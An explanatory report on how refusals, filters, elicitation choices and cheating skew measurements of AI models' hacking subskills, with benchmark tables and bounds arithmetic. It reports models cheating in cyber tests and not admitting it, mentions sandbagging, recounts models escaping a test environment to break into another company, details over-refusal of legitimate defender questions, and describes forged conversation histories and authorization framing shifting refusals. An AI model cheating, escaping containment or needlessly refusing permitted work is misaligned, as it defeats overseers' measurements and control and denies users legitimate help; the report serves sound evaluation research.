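# How refusals and weak elicitation distort measurements of AI hacking skills

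## Offensive subskills, how they are scored, and which version of a model is tested

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, and many of the skills that make a good programmer also help in breaking into programs. Developers therefore test the hacking ability of new models before release, as do government bodies, most prominently the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In these tests, models that write and repair code well have done worse at some kinds of attack, above all at binary exploitation, which means turning a memory error in compiled software into control over the program.

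It is less clear that the models are that much weaker. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests and add filters to the finished product, and testers differ in how hard they work to get a model's best performance. Any of these can lower a score even when the model has the skill. To distinguish these effects from a lack of skill, readers need to know what the tests measure and which version of the model the testers used.

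### Six kinds of attack

Security specialists divide hacking into offensive subskills, many of which testers can score separately. In security, "offensive" means attacking rather than defending.

- Web exploitation goes after the software behind a website. If a login form passes whatever a visitor types straight into a database query, an attacker can type a piece of query code in place of a name and get in without a password.
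- Reverse engineering means working out what compiled software does without its source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) lists the search for malware and vulnerabilities among its uses. An analyst might take apart a suspicious file to learn which server it contacts.
- Cryptography, in this setting, means breaking encryption that somebody has used badly. When a program encrypts two messages with the same one-time key, an attacker who holds both can cancel the key out and start recovering the texts.
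- Binary exploitation starts from a memory error. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes one in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. V8's compiler skipped a safety check when it converted values to integers, so an undefined value could turn into a very large number. If a script then used that number as a position in an array, it could reach past the array's end and read or overwrite memory belonging to other objects. Reusable partial powers of this sort are called exploit primitives, and the attacker builds on them until the program runs code of the attacker's choice.
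- Network attack means moving from one machine to the next. An intruder on an employee's laptop finds a stored administrator password and logs in to the file server with it.
- Evasion means staying unnoticed, for example by rewriting a piece of malware until antivirus software no longer recognises it.

Tests have not covered offensive subskills evenly. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared existing evaluations with the Cyberattack Chain, a standard seven-stage model of an attack that runs from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. They found that evaluators had concentrated on exploitation and neglected evasion and persistence (keeping access once inside). They wrote 50 new challenges to cover more of the chain.

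Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a survey of the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos models, separates finding a vulnerability from building an exploit for it, a distinction that applies across the listed subskills. Models before Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, were already very good at finding flaws but could rarely produce an exploit that ran arbitrary code. So a model described as "weak at binary exploitation" may be weak at building the exploit but not at finding the bug.

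### What counts as success

Capture-the-flag tasks come from security competitions. The organisers hide a string of characters, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and whoever retrieves it has solved the task. There is no partial credit. The public set Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions, and AISI keeps its own suite in four tiers from "technical non-expert" to "expert". Flags make grading easy and hard to dispute, but the tasks are less realistic because each is a short puzzle with a known solution.

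Known-vulnerability benchmarks use flaws that researchers have already found in real software. The model usually gets a description of the flaw and has to do something with it, and that something varies a lot:

- In CyberGym, with 1,507 historical vulnerabilities, the model must write code that crashes the program. The crash counts only if the patched version of the program survives it.
- In CVE-Bench, with 40 web applications, any one of eight outcomes counts, such as reading protected files or gaining higher privileges.
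- In ExploitGym, with 898 vulnerabilities, only arbitrary code execution counts, meaning that the model gets the target to run code of its choosing.
- In ExploitBench, with 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the model climbs a ladder of 16 capabilities with arbitrary code execution at the top, and earns credit for each rung.

Crashing a program is far easier than taking control of it, so a score like "70% on a vulnerability benchmark" means little unless the reader knows which outcome earned points.

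Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which the model must carry an attack through many steps, from a first foothold to a final objective. The AI Security Institute (AISI) scores two of its ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, by the average number of steps a model completes. OpenAI grades each of its 15 internal ranges as a pass or a fail. Unlike The Last Ones, AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted route in, and its security controls are stronger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) cautions that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the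 model a head start.

### What a lag is, and why it is hard to measure

A subskill lags when a model's measured ability at it is lower than its general software engineering ability. In a typical software engineering test, the model is given a code repository and a change to make, and automated checks are used to determine whether the change works. Suppose a model passes 80% of these tasks and 30% of a set of binary exploitation tasks. The 50-point gap depends on both the model's ability and choices that the two sets of test designers made independently, so it may not equal the lag.

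AISI sorts tasks into four difficulty tiers because a model can do well on beginner tasks and badly on expert ones within the same subskill. A coding benchmark and an exploitation benchmark may also differ in difficulty.

Ceilings are less obvious, because some tasks in a benchmark may be impossible. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that 60–70% of its bugs can lead to arbitrary code execution in the default setting. Epoch AI therefore estimated that a perfect attacker could exploit 65% of the 898 bugs, or about 584. A model that exploits 449 bugs has a raw score of 50% but reaches 77% of that estimated maximum. Epoch AI put CyberGym's ceiling at 95%, because about one in twenty of its descriptions is too vague to identify the flaw, and suspects the true ceiling is lower.

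The number of attempts matters even more. Many benchmarks report the average success rate of a single attempt, called "pass@1". OpenAI reports results on its ranges as "pass@16", which requires only one success in sixteen attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten scores 10% on pass@1 and about 81% on pass@16 (1 − 0.9¹⁶, if the attempts are independent).

Once strong models all score near the maximum on a benchmark, their scores no longer show which is better. Epoch AI gives this as one reason some observers rated GPT-5.5 level with Mythos Preview, because several of the benchmarks first used to compare them were close to saturated. The newer and harder ExploitBench and ExploitGym showed a large gap between the two models.

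Epoch AI addressed this by combining about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and expressing a model's position in time instead of percentage points. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Time is a better unit, but the index compares hacking scores with earlier hacking scores and leaves out software engineering, so the size of a lag is always a rough figure. It is more reliable to keep the tasks fixed, remove one obstacle, such as a filter or a small budget, and measure how much the score changes.

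### Five versions of one model

Test results depend heavily on which obstacles are in place when the test starts. Two of these, refusals and filters, are easy to confuse. In a refusal, the model itself declines a request for safety reasons, as it learned to do in training. A filter is a separate classifier that monitors requests and answers. When it detects risky use, it blocks them or passes them to a weaker model.

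OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows both a filter and a refusal in response to a request for a working exploit of a published flaw in React, a common web framework. In the ordinary product, the filter could return a notice that the chat had been flagged for possible cybersecurity risk, or the model itself could refuse and offer a version scanner and detection rules. With access for verified defenders, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained mainly to be more permissive, built a workflow for that too.

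A tester may meet any of five versions:

| Version | Filter | Refusals learned in training | Hacking skill | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | In place | In place | Standard | Anyone |
| Same model, filters off ("safeguards disabled") | Gone | May remain | Standard | Approved defenders and outside testers such as AISI |
| Version trained to permit more security work | Looser | Mostly gone for authorised work | Standard or higher | Vetted customers |
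| Helpful-only model, trained to comply with requests the released model would refuse | Gone | Nearly all gone | Close to standard | The developer's staff and some test partners |
| Maliciously fine-tuned model, given extra training by testers who imitate an attacker | Gone | Nearly all gone | Often higher, by design | Those testers; for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, potentially anyone |

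Removing a model's system-level filters can have little effect on how often it refuses. In August 2026 OpenAI reported how often its models complete requests for advanced security work, such as developing exploit chains or bypassing authentication. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with all safeguards on and 2.0% with the system-level filters removed. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the version trained to permit such work, completed 95.0%. Nearly all of the resistance to these requests came from the model's training. OpenAI chose the requests from the most sensitive end of security work, so the proportions may not hold for ordinary capture-the-flag tasks. The measure also counts only whether the model responds, not whether the resulting exploit works.

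Versions trained for security work also complicate the comparison, because the training can change both how often a model refuses and how skilled it is. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less and to be better at certain tasks, such as developing exploits, so when it outscores GPT-5.6 Sol the gain may come from either. The skill gap between the newest such model, GPT-6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Astra may be small. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber beats GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks, but *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the security lab Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long multistep tasks.

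### Would not, was not drawn out, could not

That leaves three explanations for a low score on an offensive subskill, and they call for different experiments.

A model may not complete a task because it refuses, because a filter stops it, or because it delivers something safer than the task required without saying so, like the version scanner in the React example. An automated grader that looks only for a flag or a working exploit records all of these as failures. Deliberate underperformance in tests, known as sandbagging, is another such case, and it is harder to spot because the model gives no sign of declining.

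A model may score low because the test setup did not draw out its skill. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, budget and training that testers use to get a model's best performance, and the scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and working loop. A model that lacks a debugger, or reaches its budget limit halfway through an exploit, fails for reasons that have little to do with what it knows. In its April 2026 post, OpenAI said it had seen sophisticated scaffolds get increasingly strong capabilities out of existing models by using more computing power on each task. Partly because of budget differences, Epoch AI kept only the runs with a limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) when it collected AISI's range results. It made one exception, for the older GPT-4o, whose performance had levelled off long before its limit of 10 million.

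A model may also fail a task because it lacks the skill. Testers infer this by ruling out refusal and weak elicitation, so the inference is only as reliable as those checks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what a model can do. It calls for testing a version with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals" and the best available scaffolds, plus fine-tuning if the company intends to release the weights.

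Developers need to know which explanation is right because scores trigger their safeguards. Under the same framework, a model rated High for cybersecurity needs strong safeguards before release. A model rated Critical, roughly one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, needs them while it is still in development. In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had reached that level. If refusals or a thin scaffold had held the scores down, those controls would have come later or not at all. The tests also carry a risk. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think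 tank CSIS, recounts how OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Testers who underestimate a model are likely to use a test environment too weak to contain it.

Regulators have begun to write elicitation into their rules. The EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to match what likely misusers could achieve. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this requirement with developers' reported practices, which include flexible token limits in cyber tests. A regulator who sees only the public product's score learns how well the safeguards work on ordinary requests, but little about what would happen if someone bypassed them.

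Defenders can overestimate or underestimate AI hacking skills. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy result. That result came from models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so it does not mean that any subscriber can use the public product to break into a company. But a security team that concludes from the public product's refusals that AI cannot write exploits is underestimating the threat.

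## Separating refusals from failures in a test score

If testers report both a model's refusal rate and its success rate, readers can easily calculate how much of any lag could be due to refusals.

### How refusals lower a score

Suppose a model refuses a share r of its attempts and succeeds at a rate p on the rest. The grader counts every refusal as a failure, so successes can come only from the remaining share, 1 − r. The observed score S is therefore:

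S = (1 − r) × p

A filter that blocks a run lowers the score in the same way, so r can cover both.

Here is an invented example. A model has the same true ability, 60%, at three subskills, but refuses more often at some than at others:

| Subskill (invented numbers) | True ability | Refusal rate | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web exploitation | 60% | 5% | 57% |
| Reverse engineering | 60% | 20% | 48% |
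| Binary exploitation | 60% | 35% | 39% |

The model is equally good at binary and web exploitation. Its binary exploitation score in the last column is 18 points lower only because it refuses more of those tasks.

Refusals lower a score by r × p, where r is the refusal rate and p is the score the model would have had without refusals. At the same refusal rate, stronger models therefore lose more points. A 35% refusal rate takes 21 points from a model that would have scored 60%, but only 7 from one that would have scored 20%. If refusal rates stay the same while models improve, the apparent lag grows.

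Real refusals are also concentrated in certain tasks. In *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark that splits a penetration test (an authorised trial attack) into stages, models refused only in the stages where they had to write or revise an exploit.

### Why dropping the refused runs is not enough

The obvious correction is to drop the refused runs and compute the success rate on the rest by dividing the overall success rate S by 1 − r, where r is the fraction of runs refused. For binary exploitation in the invented example, 39% divided by 0.65 gives the true rate of 60%.

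This works only because the example assumes the model would have done as well on the refused tasks as on the others. Suppose instead that a test has 50 easy tasks, of which the model would solve 90%, and 50 hard ones, of which it would solve 30%, so its true ability is again 60%. If all 35 refusals fall on hard tasks, the model solves on average 49.5 of the 65 tasks it attempts. Counting refusals as failures then underestimates its ability at 49.5%, and dropping them overestimates it at 76%.

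Refusals are plausibly more common on harder tasks, since a request for a full working exploit is both more difficult and more alarming than a request to explain a bug. The bias could also go the other way if the model refuses easy tasks whose instructions name the attack bluntly. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of AI models that grade text, describes the same statistical problem. One AI judge declined a quarter of the items on one test, while another declined none of them. Because the missing answers were not a random sample, the benchmark reports worst-case bounds next to the score on answered items.

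### Bounds that need no assumption

The same bounds work for hacking tests. Let q be the rate at which the model would have succeeded on the refused attempts if it had tried them. Its true ability A is then:

A = (1 − r) × p + r × q = S + r × q

Nobody observes q, but it cannot be below 0 or above 1. So A lies between S (the model would have failed everything it refused) and S + r (it would have solved everything it refused). For the invented example:

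- Web exploitation: between 57% and 62%
- Reverse engineering: between 48% and 68%
- Binary exploitation: between 39% and 74%

These ranges overlap, so the scores are consistent with equal ability, a lag in binary exploitation of up to 23 points (62 − 39), or a lead of up to 17 (74 − 57). Each range is as wide as the refusal rate, and running the same test more times will not narrow it.

Sometimes the bounds do show that one skill lags another. If the binary exploitation score had been 15% instead of 39%, its range would have been 15–50%. The top of that range is 7 points below the bottom of the range for web exploitation, so refusals could not explain the whole difference. The same calculation works for a harder benchmark such as ExploitGym if its testers count refusals.

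The bounds account only for refusals. They don't account for what a better scaffold or a larger budget would add, or for ordinary sampling error.

### The bounds on real scores

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran each model three times on each of 39 Cybench challenges, for 117 runs per model. They ended a run at the first refusal or filter block they detected and scored the run as a failure. They retested the three GPT-5.6 models (Sol and the smaller Terra and Luna) after OpenAI had verified their account, which loosens restrictions on security work. The table adds the score without refused runs and the bounds, both calculated from their counts.

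| Model | Score | Refused or blocked | Score without those runs | Bounds | Score after verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 7 of 117 | 100% | 94–100% | not run |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 of 117 | 87% | 79–88% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 of 117 | 99% | 66–99% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 of 117 | 100% | 9–100% | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 117 of 117 | none left | 0–100% | not run |

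The raw scores ranked Luna above Terra and Terra far above Sol, but the order reversed after verification. Sol had attempted only 11 runs the first time and solved all of them, so dropping the refusals would have given it a perfect score, 13 points higher than it later achieved. The bounds for Fable 5 correctly run from 0 to 100%, because a filter stopped every run before the model had used any tools and the test provided no evidence of its skill.

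Luna's later score is below its range, but with only 39 challenges, that may be noise. Kassianik and colleagues gave another model's score of 86% an uncertainty interval of roughly 77–95%.

### When retries help

Testers can also rerun the refused attempts. If a model refuses 35% of the time, at random and independently on each try, the chance of five refusals in a row is 0.35⁵, or about 0.5%. After four reruns, the model has attempted almost every task, and its observed binary exploitation score in the invented example rises from 39% to nearly 60%.

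Retries don't help if refusals are systematic. A model that always refuses the same 35% of tasks will still refuse them on the fifth try, and its score will stay at 39%. Fable 5 is an extreme case, because every challenge ended in a block on all three runs.

Testers can check whether refusals are random or depend on the task by running each task five times and counting the tasks that the model refused every time. If the model refused 35% of attempts at random, it would refuse about one task in 190 all five times. If it refuses a third of the tasks every time, the refusals depend on the task.

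*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on biosecurity tasks, found that refusals were inconsistent from run to run. When refusals are rare, how they are scored makes little difference to the result. *PentestEval* counted 6 refusals in 648 runs, reran them and did not treat them as failures of skill. Counting all six as successes instead of failures would have changed the score by less than one percentage point.

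Testers should rerun only the refused attempts. If they also rerun the attempts where the model tried and failed, and keep the best result, the score rises partly because the model got more tries.

### How testers label failed runs

All of this depends on r, which a flag checker does not measure. Testers have to get r from the transcripts, which record everything the model wrote, every command it ran and every result it got back.

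Searching for stock refusal phrases is the method that takes the least effort. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 attempts by nine anonymised models at 71 capture-the-flag tasks. One model typed its refusals into the tool for submitting flags, so they looked like wrong guesses in the raw results. It used that tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The model never engaged with the task in roughly 30% of its attempts, and AISI concluded that it could not say whether the model was able to solve those tasks.

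Phrase searches miss many refusals, though. In the guide *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), researchers at AISI, its US counterpart CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and other organisations describe a Cybench test with unexpectedly low scores. They read some of the failed runs and found models declining key steps as too dangerous, or stopping halfway. A search for words like "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals but missed others, because models word their refusals in different ways.

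They then had a second language model read each transcript from start to finish and choose one of four labels:

- no refusal: the model makes an earnest attempt
- partial refusal: it objects at some point but still makes real progress
- indirect refusal: it avoids the task without saying so
- critical refusal: it keeps refusing and never starts

Reading the whole transcript matters because a model may refuse at first and comply later. The automatic labels were right 99% of the time when checked against 400 hand-labelled samples.

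Indirect refusals are hard to classify. During checking, Dubois and colleagues noticed models that abandoned a task and claimed it was unsolvable or that the test environment was broken, and they widened their definition of indirect refusal to include this. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* defines refusal more narrowly, as declining because of safety rules and not because the model is unable. A model that gives up may be unable to solve the task. If testers count such runs in r, the upper bound rises and a real lack of skill can be mistaken for reluctance. If they leave them out, the upper bound may be too low. It seems safest to report the bounds with and without these runs.

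### When a refusal was really an outage

Provider errors cause a different mistake. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target*, ran four models 100 times each against one deliberately vulnerable machine, which had a web shop open to database attacks, a remote login with a weak password, and a file server that anyone could read. An early draft reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude Sonnet 4.

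The true number was zero. The testing software had recorded almost any error from Anthropic's servers as a refusal, including the message that they were overloaded. When Erdem audited the logs, all 91 "refusals" turned out to be that message. Other evidence pointed the same way:

- The errors came back in about half a second, while real answers took two to five seconds.
- In one run the model carried out four attack steps before the fifth call failed, all under the same instructions.
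- Other developers reported the same errors during the same hours.

These errors cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs, and the other 61 all succeeded. The bounds are therefore 61–100%, the same as for 39 refusals. But here a tester can wait for the servers to recover and run the test again, and the conclusion about safety training is completely different.

The corrected zero also has limits. Erdem tried only one prompt wording, which described the test as authorised, and the software repeated this if a model refused in its first two turns. The four models were much older than the GPT-5.6 models that refused so often on Cybench.

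*BioSecBench-Refusal* separates refusals from other failures in two steps. Simple rules first remove provider blocks, server errors and runs that produced no output, and a judge model then reads the remaining transcripts for refusals. The paper reports refusals and provider blocks as shares of all attempts, so readers can see how often each occurred.

### What a paired comparison must hold fixed

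To measure what refusals cost, and not just bound it, testers run each task with the obstacle and again without it, then compare the results task by task. Task difficulty then cancels out. Everything else has to stay the same, and the two studies show how easily it doesn't:

- **Sampling settings.** Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Erdem meant to set it to 0.3 for all four models, but left the setting out of the requests to Claude, which ran at the default of 1.0.
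- **Memory.** The three cloud models saw only the opening messages and the ten latest ones, while the local model kept its full history. That matters when an attack needs a password found many steps earlier.
- **Target and time.** Two models attacked one machine and two attacked a replacement. Claude's success rate on the database attack fell from 84% in its first 50 runs to 54% in its last 50 as the outage went on.
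- **Tools, budget, number of attempts and stopping rules.** If one arm ends at the first refusal and the other lets the model continue, the difference mixes the two policies.

The before-and-after scores for the GPT-5.6 models don't meet this standard, as Kassianik and colleagues warn, because the date and possibly OpenAI's systems changed along with the account. A second test in the same study suggests that something else did change. In a defensive exercise, the three models searched security logs for traces of an attack. They had refused nothing before verification, yet their scores dropped by 12 to 14 points afterwards.

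That drop is about as large as the gap between the Cybench scores without refused runs and the later scores. So the later scores might be lower because the refused tasks were harder, or because the models did worse at everything that week. Sol's jump from 9% to 87% is far too big for such drift to explain, but the smaller changes are hard to interpret. Comparisons of open-weight models, such as Gemma, Qwen and Llama, with versions that have had their refusals removed need the same controls.

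### Shortcuts that raise a score

Scores can also be too high if models cheat. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked sometimes tried forbidden shortcuts in its cyber tests without being prompted to. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope or against the rules, and the model takes it to reach the goal in a way the task should not allow. Examples include searching the internet for the solution, attacking a system other than the target, and probing the test software for the answer.

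The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. More capable models did not try to cheat more often.

Most attempts to cheat gain nothing. CAISI searched its older test logs in 2025 and found that successful cheating was fairly rare on most benchmarks. On Cybench, models often tried to guess the flag but never guessed it correctly. However, GPT-5 solved three challenges, and the older model o3 solved one, by finding the flag or a written solution online. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to send a web server one crafted request that would put the server in an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader counted that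 as a success.

If a share c of all attempts succeeded through a shortcut, the lower bound on true ability falls to S − c, because only the remaining successes show the intended skill. The upper bound stays at S + r, because the model might have solved the tasks it cheated on without the shortcut.

To find c, AISI uses a language model that reads each run in full, including the visible reasoning, and marks the runs and actions that broke the rules. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that staff had found by hand. It still misses some cases, so the published rates are minimums. AISI also has people review transcripts for every capability result it publishes, to check that cheating has not inflated the score.

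Two easier checks did not work. When AISI asked models what they had done, they did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning was not enough either, because Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, according to The Decoder.

AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has successfully cheated in its published results. But reviewers can rule out only the shortcuts they notice, and AISI expects its current methods may become less effective as models improve.

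## Uneven refusal rates across offensive subskills

Refusals make a model falsely appear to lag in one subskill only when it declines requests for that subskill more often than for others. In practice, a model may answer nearly every question about log files and decline every request for an exploit. These differences seem to depend much more on how a request sounds than on how hard it is.

### Where refusals come from

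Developers teach refusals late in training. Human or AI raters compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. When raters prefer "I can't help with that" to working ransomware, the model learns to decline that request and similar ones.

The model has to judge from the text alone how closely a request resembles a harmful one. It cannot check who is asking or whether they own the target, and its decision does not depend on how difficult the request is. Refusals should therefore be most common for exploit writing and malware, where the request explicitly asks for an attack tool. They should be least common for reconnaissance, such as listing the open ports on a network, because it looks like ordinary administration. Reverse engineering should fall in between, because a malware analyst and a software pirate ask for the same disassembly.

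*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, April 2024), from Meta, was an early attempt to measure the side effects. It defined the false refusal rate as the percentage of harmless prompts that a model declines because it mistakes them for dangerous ones. The researchers wrote legitimate requests that sound like attacks, such as asking for help with scanning a network. Several models declined fewer than 15% of them, while CodeLlama-70B, a model built for programming, declined 70%. A single rate for all topics can't show which subskills are most affected, though.

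Refusal rates also vary with the form of the request. The review *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) describes RMCBench, a 2024 test of 11 models on 473 requests for malicious code. The models refused 40% of the requests that described the code in words, but only 12% of those that started from existing code.

### 2,390 questions from a defence competition

The most direct evidence of uneven refusal rates comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 2,390 single-question conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. In this competition, student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every question had a legitimate purpose, so every refusal was a mistake.

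| Conversations | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| With GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| With Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model | 6.6% |
| Containing an attack word such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" | 30.5% |
| Containing no such word | 11.2% |
| Stating authorization, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
| Not stating it | 11.6% |
| About system hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
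| About malware analysis | 34.3% |
| About vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| About incident response | 18.9% |
| About log analysis | 0% |

The attack words nearly triple the refusal rate but account for only a small part of all refusals. The percentages imply that about 118 of the 2,390 prompts contained one of the eleven words, so roughly 255 of the 291 refusals were on prompts with none of them.

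Campbell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training classifiers to predict which prompts a model would refuse. They scored each classifier by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen accepted one, so guessing would score 0.5. A classifier that used only the attack words and authorization phrases scored 0.572. One that used an embedding, a list of numbers representing the meaning of the whole prompt, scored 0.827. Refused prompts also clustered. On average, the models had refused 32.7% of the ten prompts closest in meaning to a refused prompt, compared with 12.3% of the ten closest to an accepted one. The models seem to have learned to refuse prompts close in meaning to the harmful examples, and attack words move a prompt closer to them.

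Surprisingly, models refused more often when prompts said the work was authorized. Perhaps a justification marks a request as sensitive, or the models have learned that people who try to trick them often claim permission. When the researchers rewrote refused prompts to remove the claim of authorization, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

That test is weaker than it looks because rewriting only the prompts that a model refused can only lower the refusal rate, and some would have succeeded on a second try without rewriting. The paper reports no control that resent the same prompts unchanged. The highest refusal rate in the data, 50.0% for prompts with both an attack word and an authorization claim, is based on about five refusals in ten prompts.

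*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary for Scale AI, the company behind the study, reports one partial exception to the effect of context. Models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a defender described an attack already under way, but this benefit vanished when the request also included attack words or authorization claims.

The rates by task type need the most care, since they are the figures that bear on subskills:

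- A keyword search assigned the categories, and a prompt that matched several went to the first on the list. "Exploit" is both an attack word and a keyword for vulnerability assessment, so the two results are not independent.
- The paper gives no number of prompts per category. A rate of 43.8% could be 7 refusals in 16 prompts or 70 in 160.
- The refusal detector also searched for phrases, including "could be used for". Advice on hardening a server could easily contain that phrase without refusing anything. In a check on 200 responses the detector flagged 50%, while human annotators flagged 35%.

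The order of the categories is plausible, except that system hardening may rank first partly because of the detector. The rates themselves are much less certain. They also come from 2024 models answering defenders' questions, so they can't be used as the refusal rate for a 2026 exploitation benchmark.

### The same task with different wording

A better test of whether refusals follow difficulty keeps the underlying problem fixed and changes the request. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) did this in *CyberDualEval* with 430 known vulnerabilities. They asked a model to explain each flaw, write a proof of concept (an input that shows the bug is real), and write a working exploit, using a separate session for each task.

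Every explanation counted as safe and every exploit as risky. Proofs of concept can be either, so three security experts rated each from 1 to 4 by how close it would bring an attacker to a usable weapon, and ratings of 3 and 4 counted as risky. Pairs of ratings agreed on whether a proof of concept was safe or risky only 82% of the time.

Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request and between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything. On the tasks with automatic checks, they succeeded on 62–68% of safe requests and 59–64% of risky ones.

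Among models that attempted the tasks, the risky requests were only slightly harder than the safe ones. When a closed model scores zero on exploits because it refused them, the drop from its score on explanations is due to refusal rather than a lag in skill.

The effect of wording also shows up within a single subskill. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, tested eight models on web vulnerabilities such as database injection and authorization bypass. The models worked as agents, in the same scaffold, and the researchers varied the setting:

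- In the easy setting, the target was a bare practice page, shown to the model under the address of a real public website. Refusing here is a false refusal, because the page was harmless.
- In the medium setting, the same kinds of flaw sat on detailed pages that the researchers had blended into real websites, again under the real address.
- In the hard setting, the model had only to examine a feature of a real website and plan a vulnerability assessment, without attacking anything.

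All the real sites belonged to government, healthcare, electricity or transport, where the researchers argue that agents should always refuse.

| Model | Refused, practice page | Refused, realistic site | Refused, planning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | at most 5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% | 0% |
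| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | at most 5% | 0% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | at most 5% | 4% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every harmless practice page and none of the realistic sites, which is close to the reverse of what a safety team would want. The vulnerability types were the same, so web skill doesn't explain the difference.

Jones and colleagues trace much of this to the web address and the framing of the task. When they hid real sites behind an address that normally means "this computer", models recognised the sites as real at most 15% of the time. When the real address was visible, most models recognised that the site was live, and most carried on. When asked afterwards why they had complied, models mostly cited the scope and rules of engagement in the prompt. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but this pattern is hard to reconcile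 with the competition data, where claims of permission were associated with more refusals.

Both results may be right. The competition prompts contained only a brief claim of authorization and went to chat models from 2024, while the web agents were newer and received instructions closer to a work order. Erdem also found no lasting refusals in 400 agent runs that described the test as authorized. Nobody seems to have compared a short claim with a full set of rules on the same models and tasks, so a tester can't know in advance whether an authorization statement will raise or lower r.

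### What came earlier in the conversation

An agent sees a long record of its own earlier steps when it makes each decision, and that record changes what it will do. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 150 real questions from a security forum to eight models. They sorted the responses into refusals, partial help, full compliance and provider blocks, where the model returned no answer.

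In the first experiment they used the 50 questions whose purpose was ambiguous and placed a forged history in front of each. In it, the model appeared already to have either answered or refused the same question twice. Across 400 pairings of question and model, the models fully complied:

- 75.3% of the time with no history
- 57.8% after forged refusals
- 81.0% after forged acceptances

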